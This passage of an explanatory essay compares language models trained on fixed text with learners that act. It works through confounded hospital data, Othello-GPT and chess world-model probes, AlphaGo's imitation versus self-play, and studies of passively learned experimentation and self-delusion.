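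### Levine on copying minds

Sergey Levine, who builds robots at the company Physical Intelligence, thinks the projection is mostly of people. Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, tries to explain why models that predict text have become so much more capable than models that predict video, although video contains far more of the physical world. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of things on a wall. (The Alignment Forum post *The cave allegory revisited* puts GPT in a deeper cave still, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talking about them.)

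Levine argues that language models get their abilities by observing the human mind and copying what it does. He contrasts this with the idea that the mind itself may learn by something like next-token prediction. That idea is tempting because next-token prediction is a simple algorithm that yields many of the mind's abilities, and scientists prefer simple theories that explain a lot, as Hooke's law does for springs. Levine instead calls training on text "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People had to learn from experience how to represent the world, and a language model can skip that step by copying some of their representations. A video model can't copy from people in this way, so it has to find its own.

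He gave a concrete example of part of this in an interview with Patel in September 2025. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model that tries to predict everything in the picture could use all its capacity on the ice particles in the clouds and never learn to predict the pedestrians. Text, he said, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

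If Levine is right, language models learn mostly from the action tokens, since those show people's reasoning. The comparison with video isn't enough to establish this, because text is also far more compact and selective than video, and that alone might explain much of the difference. The pasted error message is also a problem for a strict version of his view, because it is part of the text but doesn't record anyone's thinking.

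But a model that copies human minds can also learn about the world, because those minds learned about it first. Levine told Patel that one can now show a model a sign saying that a floor is slippery, ask what will happen to someone who walks on it, and get a sensible answer, which no self-driving car could have given in 2009. The model learned this from people who had slipped or knew someone who had. Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, builds its robot model on Gemma, an open language model from Google, and adds a module that produces movements. Levine values the language model as prior knowledge about the world, which Sutton says it cannot be. Levine still thinks robots need a lot of data from their own work.

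### What the written record leaves out

The programmer's thread is an unusually good record because it is complete, in order, and copied from a machine. Most of the corpus is worse in several ways.

Other people took these actions in their own situations. A thread like hers tends to start after the writer has tried the obvious fixes, so bugs that somebody solved at the first attempt rarely appear. Zhu writes that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions when somebody intervenes in an unfamiliar way or when an interaction runs long.

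Other records omit many of the failures. Suppose a hundred laboratories try a procedure and it works in twenty of them. All twenty publish their results, as do eight of the eighty where it failed. In the published text, the procedure works in 20 of 28 cases, or 71 percent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give a success rate of 71 percent instead of the true 20 percent, and training it on more text of the same kind won't correct the error.

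What people write down affects what a model knows. *Rewriting History* (2025) added documents relevant to particular facts to the pretraining data, or removed them, and then checked whether the model learned the facts. Adding documents consistently promoted learning and removing them suppressed it, but models sometimes failed to learn a fact despite the added documents and sometimes learned one despite the removal. A model is therefore less likely to learn a result that nobody reported, though it may be able to infer it from other information.

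Physical skills and ordinary speech are missing for a different reason. People rarely need to write them down. Spiegel notes that a person can play a whole board game with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. Tenenbaum points out in *Language Is Not All You Need* that young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without language, so much of what they know may never have needed words. Most conversations are also never recorded. Those that survive as text come disproportionately from people who write on the internet, and they lack tone of voice and facial expressions.

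Researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up*. They trained one model from scratch on text, images and video. Given a picture and a command to move, it could predict the next view about as well as competing systems, with only one percent of its data coming from the navigation task. The researchers attribute this mainly to the general training. Recorded video is as fixed as recorded text, and the model has no influence on either. Video can therefore supply some of what text leaves out without letting the model act, which is evidence against blaming all the gaps on the lack of action.

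Finally, training calculates the loss the same way for invented outcomes as for real ones. When a hacker in a thriller types a password and the screen reads "ACCESS GRANTED", the novelist made up that result. A model can learn to tell thrillers from forum threads, since the surrounding text usually shows the genre and recognising it lowers the loss. Honest mistakes are harder for it to detect, because someone who writes "that fixed it" when the bug had only gone away for the afternoon sounds just like someone who fixed it.

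### When an accurate record gives the wrong advice

Even if people truthfully recorded everything that happened, a model could still learn the wrong lesson about what to do. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients with some illness, 100 with severe cases and 100 with mild ones. The doctors keep a certain drug mainly for severe cases, so 90 percent of the severe patients get it, compared with 10 percent of the mild ones.

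| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 36 of 90 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Recovered without it | 2 of 10 (20%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

The drug raises recovery from 20 to 40 percent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 percent in mild ones. Yet among all patients, 45 percent of those who took it recovered, against 74 percent of those who didn't. The drug looks harmful overall because most of the people who took it were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

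If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 40 of the 100 severe patients would recover and 90 of the 100 mild ones, which is 65 percent overall. If it withheld the drug from everyone, the figure would be 50 percent. The standard notation keeps the two questions apart by writing "do" for an intervention:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

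The two lines use the same recovery rates within each group and differ only in their weights. The weights in the first line are the shares of severe and mild cases among people who happened to get the drug, and those in the second are the shares among all patients.

Suppose a language model trains on 200 short notes that say only whether the patient got the drug and whether they recovered. After "was given the drug and", the model gets its lowest average loss, about 0.69 for that word, by giving "recovered" a probability of 0.45. If it instead used 0.65, the right figure for deciding whether to give everyone the drug, its average loss would rise to about 0.77. Training would push it back towards 0.45, and a patient who asked it for advice would get the answer that the drug makes recovery less likely.

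This is the best argument for Sutton's side, and it's more precise than his own. The outcome tokens are accurate, and the model predicts them as well as anyone could, but it has learned what tends to follow when doctors choose the treatment. A learner that chose the treatment itself, without regard to severity, would observe the 65 and 50 percent rates directly.

Text can avoid the problem in two ways. One is to explain why people acted. If the notes read "she was very ill, so we gave her the drug", the model can learn the four recovery rates in the table separately and give good advice to anyone who says how ill they are. The debugging thread also does this, because the error message that prompted each edit appears just above it. If a new patient doesn't mention severity, the model still has to average over all patients, and plain next-token prediction won't do that unprompted. It will treat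 the drug as a sign that the patient was probably very ill.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) notes that by 2020 statisticians were studying how to use text to adjust for confounding. *Integrating Unstructured Text into Causal Inference* (2026) used language models to estimate the effect of a treatment from text alone, and the estimates were consistent with those from tabular data. This agreement is an encouraging sign of how much information text preserves, but it doesn't by itself show that the estimates were right. If neither the table nor the notes recorded severity, both estimates would be biased in the same direction.

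People also run experiments and publish the results. A medical journal might report that doctors assigned a drug by coin toss, and that 65 percent of patients recovered with it and 50 percent without it. Because of the coin toss, who got the drug didn't depend on how sick they were. A model that learns to predict "65" in that sentence has learned the result of an intervention, which can be hard to find in thousands of ordinary case notes. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific text is full of causal claims because its purpose is to make them. It cites work in which GPT-4 did substantially better than chance at picking which of two things causes the other, using cues such as the order of events and descriptions of physical mechanisms.

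However, the loss rewards predicting the trial and the case notes wherever each occurs, regardless of which is more reliable. A model that gives good medical advice must have learned to rely on the trial from the way people argue about evidence or from later training.

### Pearl on what models can take from such reports

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung concerns which things occur together, the middle rung concerns what will happen if someone acts, and the top rung concerns what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Data from one rung can't by themselves answer questions on a higher one. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl argued that machine learning was stuck on the lowest rung.

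ChatGPT made Judea Pearl reconsider his restrictions on what a system can learn from data alone. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked the possibility that the training text "would itself contain causal information". He said the restrictions no longer apply in the same way because text may hold information from the upper two rungs of his ladder of causation, interventions and counterfactuals. He compared this to learning about causes from teachers who can't run experiments and who learned what they know from other teachers and from books.

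Pearl's test case was a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held fire. ChatGPT's first answer was that shooting people is dangerous. After some prompting, it answered that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl graded this A+. He still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting all over again on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was judging a 2023 chatbot, so his view is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

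Pearl's general view has lasted better. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that language models summarise "world models, authored by people like you and me", rather than discover them from data. His example was hospital data on treatments, which reach the models as interpretations by doctors who already have ideas about the disease. When Harris asked whether one couldn't just put in the data as well, Pearl answered that no amount of scaling up will get causation out of correlation.

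For the 200 patients, this means the interpretation is more useful than the data. A model given every row of a table that omits severity would infer that the drug does harm. A doctor's remark that the drug works but that the ward saves it for the worst cases would correct this error. But if no doctor has understood how the ward's use of the drug skews the results, the text contains only the misleading figures.

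Pearl doesn't think acting completely solves the problem either. Mackenzie asked him whether reinforcement learning, which does train on interventions, gets a machine to the middle rung, and he put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can tell which of two moves wins more often, but he said it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried. This seems too strong for a neural network, which will give some estimate for an untried move based on similar positions. The quality of that estimate depends on which games the network has learned from.

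## Board games learned from game records and from play

Board games allow a direct comparison between learning from records and learning from play. People have recorded millions of games, and a computer program can apply the rules exactly to find the position that follows any legal move, including moves the recorded players didn't try. Researchers can train one network on the records and another through play, then have the two play each other.

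A list of recorded moves is a fixed corpus, so the three questions have the same answers as for ordinary pretraining. The model has no influence on the moves, each recorded move is a target, and the standard comes from the people who played. Unlike the debugging thread, most game records contain only the actions, so the reader has to work out the board position.

### A network that saw only lists of moves

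In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs across the board, so the legal moves depend on all the earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. They used the ordinary next-token loss and gave the model no rules, no picture of the board and no hint that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and the other from about 112,000 championship games.

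On games it had not seen, the random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

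The moves in the random games were picked uniformly from the legal ones, with no attempt to win. In a position with ten legal moves, a model gets its lowest average loss, 2.30, by giving each a probability of 0.1, which it can do only if it can distinguish the ten legal squares from the rest. The model is therefore scored against moves produced by the rules and a random number generator, not by a human writer. The corpus is fixed, but every token in it depends on how an environment responded to earlier actions.

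Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained probes, which are separate classifiers that take a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) and guess whether a given square is black, white or empty. A two-layer probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares in the best layer of the random-game network, compared with at least 25 percent in an untrained one. Simpler, linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a linear form. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later researchers found that the network does store it linearly.

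A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. To test whether the network used its internal board, Li and colleagues altered that board. They paused the computation partway through and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen disc had changed colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network partly restored the original colour from information they had not changed. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

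The predictions followed the altered board closely. On average, the network wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves per position, whereas its original predictions would have had about 2.68 errors on the new board. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions. Those boards can't have appeared in any game record, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the board it represented.

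To keep this internal board up to date, the network has to work out which discs each move flips. Sutton requires the same of a transition model, and Othello-GPT learned to do it without any of its own moves getting a response. Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so this doesn't show that a model trained on the internet has learned the same for kitchens and hospitals. But it disproves the general claim that a learner can't get a transition model by predicting a fixed record of other players' actions. Other kinds of network give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99 percent accuracy.

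### When play leaves the recorded paths

A model can score almost perfectly at predicting legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh will make legal predictions in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

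Vafa and colleagues gave Li's two Othello networks a harder test. Each network generated whole games, but at each move the program had some chance of replacing the network's choice with another legal move picked at random. They called these replacements detours and counted how many games stayed legal to the end.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|
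| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, more than half of the games contain none. Most of the games that did contain one therefore seem to have ended in an illegal move. Good players rarely make pointless moves, so the records used to train the championship network contain few of the positions that follow one. The robot trained on another robot's log had the same problem with a corridor the other robot never entered.

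The loss also doesn't distinguish bad moves from illegal ones if strong players never make either. The network gets the same training whether the rules forbid putting a disc on a certain square in a given position or doing so just loses the game. Random games avoid this problem because their moves are chosen without regard to quality.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether each network correctly treats two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. The random-game network did so for 98 percent of boards and the championship network for practically none. The test is strict, because a network fails on a pair of openings if it accepts even one sampled continuation after one opening but not after the other. The boards also came from random games, which are unlike the games the championship network trained on. That network had trained on fewer than a hundredth as many games, so the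 comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of record from the effect of the amount.

In a larger study of chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models of about 86 million parameters each. Some were trained on random games and others on games between people or chess engines, with 500,000 to 16 million games per model. On ordinary test games, the models with the most data chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then tested them against an adversary that uses the model's probabilities to choose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

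None of the models was sound, meaning that none always chose a legal move. This standard is very strict, since a single error in any reachable position fails it, but many of the models failed it badly. The adversary made the model trained on 10 million random games choose an illegal move 97 percent of the time, so random records alone do not make a chess model sound. More data made the models more reliable, whatever kind of games they were trained on.

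The model trained with the ordinary loss on 16 million human games looked much better at first. When games started from openings in its training data, the adversary caused an illegal move in a little under 40 percent of them. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86 percent. Even with an opponent that moved at random, it rose from 11 to 50 percent. The model had looked sound partly because its moves kept returning play to the kinds of positions in its training data.

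Balogh and Jelasity also found less use of an internal board than Li and colleagues had. Their probes could read the chess position from the network's last layer, but the changes to the activations that would correct the probe's board barely overlapped with the changes that would correct the next move. When a model trained on many games was tricked into an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board as well, so the model had the information to rule it out but did not use it. Balogh and Jelasity didn't repeat Li and colleagues' experiment of altering the board across several layers, so the two results may differ because of the method as well as the game.

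However, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess model with 270 million parameters can recombine familiar elements in positions unlike those in its training data. That model receives the current position as its input, so it never has to work out from a list of moves where the pieces are. Keeping track of the board may be the harder part of the task, and a learner given only a record of actions has to do it itself.

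### Outplaying the players in the records

Making legal moves is the lowest standard for a network that imitates players. A higher standard is playing better than they do. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives the usual view that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on games from the chess site Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The networks had about 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of the game record, without being given the board position or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then measured the networks' strength in 300 games each against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three levels of difficulty.

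The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when Zhang and colleagues removed almost all the randomness from the networks' choice of moves. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

This happens because the network combines many players, whose mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three players each find the right move in some position half the time. When they go wrong, one loses a bishop, another a knight and the third a pawn. A network trained on equal numbers of their games will give the right move a probability of 0.5 and each blunder about 0.17. If it picks moves according to those probabilities, it will be right half the time, like the players, but if it always picks the most probable move, it will be right every time.

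A setting called temperature controls this choice. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the right move in the example rises from 50 to 75 percent. At 0.001, the lowest setting that Zhang and colleagues used, the program is practically certain to choose that move.

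Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary for the network to outperform the best player in their idealised setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Without it, a network that has learned the data perfectly plays like a player drawn at random from the group, so its average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. With a low temperature, the network can outperform even a single player it learned from, if that player usually knows the right move and errs at random.

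The method fails when players share a mistake. If all three players in the example fall for the same trap 60 percent of the time, the network at low temperature will fall for it every time, which makes it worse than any of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar limited the third network. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the games of weaker players. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

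Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making one terrible move.

A model that imitates game records can therefore play better than any single player in them. The claim that imitation cannot exceed its source is closer to the truth if the source is everything the players collectively know. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

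Some of the same researchers later studied other ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. When 100 experts each had only 20 percent of the facts right but made different errors, a network trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. A network can also benefit if people write mostly about what they know, since lawyers, for example, will then write most of the text about law. And it may combine facts known to different people, for instance if one expert wrote which town a woman was born in and another wrote which country that town is in.

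This last possibility goes beyond removing errors, because no single expert could have answered the question. But somebody must still have written down each piece. From the experts' writing alone, a learner can't get a fact that none of them had and that doesn't follow from what they wrote, or correct an error that all of them made. In a game, a learner can get past both limits by playing.

### AlphaGo, from imitation to self-play

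In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board than the other. For a long time the game was too hard for computers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. A later version beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

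AlphaGo's first network learned by imitation. It trained on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and it came to predict the human player's move 57.0 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. Silver and colleagues then made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The two training rules are almost the same:

imitation: change in weights ∝ gradient of ln p(human's move)

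self-play: change in weights ∝ z × gradient of ln p(own move)

Here z is +1 if the network went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. The imitation rule makes the human's move more likely. The self-play rule makes the network's own moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. So under self-play, the answers to the three questions change to yes, a reward, and the rules of Go. The result of a single game doesn't show which moves were good, so the network has to learn that from a great many games.

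After this second stage, the network won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitation network it started from. But when Silver and colleagues combined the networks with a look-ahead search, the imitation network worked better. They thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas the network trained to win had narrowed to one. Optimising a single learner can remove the variety found in records of many people's choices.

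Self-play also helped where there were too few records. AlphaGo used another network to estimate who was winning. When Silver and colleagues trained this network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. They then replaced the records with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

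### The same network trained on human games and on its own

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it with random weights, so that its first games were random too. For each move the program searched ahead, trying out 1,600 continuations and spending more of them on moves that were turning out well. It played a move chosen according to how the search had divided its attempts. When the game was over, training reduced this loss:

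loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

In the first term, v is the network's estimate of the result, and z is the actual result. In the second, p(a) is the probability the network gave move a before the search, and π(a) is the probability the search gave it. If the search gives one move 0.7 and another 0.3, training moves the network's probabilities for those moves towards these values.

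The second term of AlphaGo Zero's loss is the same as the loss of next-token prediction, except that the search's probabilities replace the one-hot list. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from targets as well as from game results, and most of its training looks mathematically like ordinary supervised learning. It differs in where the targets came from, because the network had taken part in the play that led to each position, and the search that produced the target had tested the network's suggested moves against the rules.

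Silver and colleagues also trained a second network with the same architecture on human games. The loss had the same form, but the move target was a one-hot encoding of the human's move, and the game's result had less weight. The two training runs therefore had nearly the same loss but different sources of data.

| After three days of training | Human games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
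| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues write that it was also better at predicting who won, but the errors in their own table show the opposite. The human-trained network was the stronger player at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves had come with large gains in playing strength. That pattern held among networks that all learned from human games, but not once a network could learn through self-play that some human moves were mistakes.

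AlphaGo Zero strongly supports Sutton's argument, because it found improvements that training on human games would have penalised. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations that nobody had known. It also learned skills in a different order from humans, and was surprisingly late to learn ladders, the long chains of captures that beginners learn early.

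The match results are better known, but they don't isolate the effect of the data source as well. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The older version had learned partly from human games, but it also had an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, the newer design rated about 1,200 Elo points higher (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). The network design, rather than the source of the data, may therefore explain much of the 100–0 score.

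AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it shared AlphaGo Zero's design and training method, though it started from human games and kept some hand-built features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 to 11 after 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play. This fits Sutton's remark that starting from human knowledge has worked badly in practice. But Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games had hardly stopped it from learning more than people knew.

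Even the comparison between the two identical networks changed several things at once. The self-play network made its own moves, got targets from a search that played better than the network did alone, and never ran out of new games. We can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed. The search certainly mattered a lot, because without it the final network's rating dropped from 5,185 to 3,055, below that of the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

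### What Go provides and most of life does not

People's knowledge of Go also came from playing millions of games over thousands of years, and every game had a result. The human records contained many actions and their consequences, but a network trained on them still lost to one that learned from its own games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that the same method worked for other games. Its program, AlphaZero, is Patel's example of a learner that needs no human data.

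AlphaGo Zero, however, could try moves in its environment quickly and with almost no risk. It simulated 1,600 continuations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At roughly 150 moves a game, it played more than 700 million moves in its first three days and simulated over a trillion continuations. A doctor can't treat the same patient in 1,600 ways and keep the best result, and the programmer's employer would not let her try 1,600 versions of a script on its customers.

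AlphaGo Zero also didn't have to learn the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues supplied the exact rules, and the search used them to work out the position after every move it considered. In Sutton's terms, they gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect transition model, and it learned how to use it. Othello-GPT had to learn the rules from game records, and it was not trained to win. The best-known success of learning from play therefore doesn't show how well a learner would do if it had to discover the consequences of its actions in a world whose rules nobody can write down.

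Go also has a winner, but the scoring rules that people use don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled who controls which areas, as a beginner's games often do. Silver and colleagues therefore trained their program under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any final position. Proof checkers and software tests can score a language model's work in mathematics and programming in a similar way. For most of what people ask a language model, such as how to comfort a friend or whether to take a job, nobody has written a rule for scoring the answer.

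## A learner trained on records of experiments and then allowed to act

Othello-GPT learned only from records, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from play. A language model does some of each. In pretraining it reads what other people did, and after release it may run programs, search the web and read the results. It therefore matters whether a learner can learn from records alone how to find things out by acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist just by reading a textbook of past experiments, and then carry out successful new ones.

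### Copying an expert who experiments

The main test has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The causal links, their strengths and the amount of random noise change in every episode, so knowing what caused what in one episode doesn't help in the next. In the first phase of each episode, the player gets five steps, and at each step sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees what happens to the rest. In the second phase, the player is given one variable and has to find the intervention that raises it most.

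The expert is a program that intervenes on all five variables in turn, starting with one chosen at random, and then makes the best choice for the named variable. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to predict the expert's actions. The transformer received the observations, and training raised the probability it gave to the expert's next action. It never acted during training. The three questions therefore have nearly the same answers as for pretraining. The learner had no influence on its data, it was given a target, and the standard came from a demonstrator.

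The researchers built the training records so that D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, although a confounder such as A could still make the two correlated. An expert who had to raise E therefore never had a reason to choose D, and a learner could have done well in training with the rule "never use D to raise E". In the test that rule was wrong, because the strongest influence on E ran through D. To do well, the learner had to notice in its own experiments that E changed when it set D.

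The learner came close to the optimal reward, both when D was the best variable to set and when D lay on the path between the best variable and E. Lampinen and colleagues also compared its choices with four shortcuts. Two used the experiments crudely. One repeated the intervention that had given the named variable its highest value, and the other repeated the intervention that had changed it most, with the sign flipped if the change was downward. The other two shortcuts ignored the difference between setting a variable and watching it, and picked the variable with the steepest regression slope, one controlling for the other variables and one not. The learner's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched any of the shortcuts.

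The learner did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments in the first phase, in both training and testing, with watching the variables vary by themselves. It did worse still with no first phase. So the learner had learned from the records how to find things out, but it had to get the facts about each new episode from its own actions. Its weights stayed fixed while it did this, and it kept the results in its context. This would count as learning from experience according to Silver and Sutton's footnote.

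The learner's performance also depended on how many different causal structures the records covered. The main training set covered 1,277. When it covered only 428, the learner handled the new link less well, and with 195 it did poorly and got worse as training went on. More records of the same few structures would not have helped, because the supply of episodes was already unlimited.

### Choosing experiments and explaining them

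Testing five variables in five steps takes no judgement about what to test. Lampinen and colleagues therefore built a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. At test time, the cue marked combinations that had never occurred in training. The learner soon managed to intervene exactly once on each marked variable and ignore the rest, then used the results to earn high rewards. This skill is more flexible than repeating a fixed routine, but the learner still relied on the cue to identify which variables might be relevant, which a scientist would have to guess.

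Another series of tests used a small room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode one of these features mattered, and the learner was not told which. It got a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. It also had a magic wand that could change an object, so it could make one object the only square one, pick it up, and find out from the reward whether shape mattered.

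In training, the environment supplied written explanations, for example that the object was correct because it was uniquely square. The learner had to predict these as well as the expert's actions, and without them it learned much less readily. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the records fitted three rules equally well. When each rule later picked out a different object, learners that had predicted explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had predicted explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The doctor's remark about saving a drug for the worst cases would help in the same way. A wrong explanation would presumably have influenced the learners just as strongly.

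Lampinen and colleagues then turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict the next token. The prompt contained four complete games in which only two of the three features ever counted, and the test was a game in which the third one did. If the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, Chinchilla could work out that the new feature counted and choose the right object. If they included neither, it had some success with the familiar features but not with the new one.

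The prompts were favourable because the researchers tried ten for each condition and kept the one that did best on the familiar features. Chinchilla also did much worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the right feature. Texture came last in the expert's order, so if texture was the feature held back for the test, none of those examples showed the expert trying it. The experiment shows that a model trained only on text can follow and extend an experimental procedure, but not that it would have thought of experimenting without the four examples.

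Lampinen and colleagues state two conditions for these results: the records must show somebody experimenting, and the learner must be able to intervene later. The debugging thread meets the first condition, but the 200 hospital notes do not. They also point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper, which is a good answer to Pearl's older claim about the lowest rung. But the causal structures they tested were small and had no loops, and the learner had few possible experiments to choose from. They also expect that training a model on its own actions would generally produce more robust strategies.

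### Mistaking a guess for an expert's knowledge

The expert in the five-variable test had to find the causal links through steps the learner could see. Real experts often start with knowledge that doesn't appear in their records. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game with two boxes in *Shaking the foundations* to explain what can then go wrong.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model that learns the records perfectly gives each box a probability of 0.5 of being opened, and after either choice gives the prize a probability of 1. As predictions about the expert, these can't be improved.

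When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box effectively at random. If it picks box 1, "box 1" becomes part of its context, and it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there. It would be just as certain after picking box 2. Half the time it will find a frog. The model treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is because the expert's choice was such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

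The hidden location is a confounder, as severity was in the hospital. If θ stands for the number of the box with the prize, then

P(prize | box 1) = P(θ = 1 | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

The remedy is to treat what the world does as evidence and what the model itself does as an intervention. Suppose the model has taken action a and observed o. The two ways of updating its probabilities for θ are

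own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the middle factor, the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken this action. It belongs in the calculation only if such an expert took the action.

A single choice leads to one wrong forecast, but the damage is worse when the model has to choose repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model initially gives arm 3 a probability of 0.2 of being the best, then pulls it and wins nothing. If the model treats its own pull as evidence, the pull multiplies the odds on arm 3 by 6 and the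 loss divides them by 3, so the odds double and the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss. If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to about 0.08.

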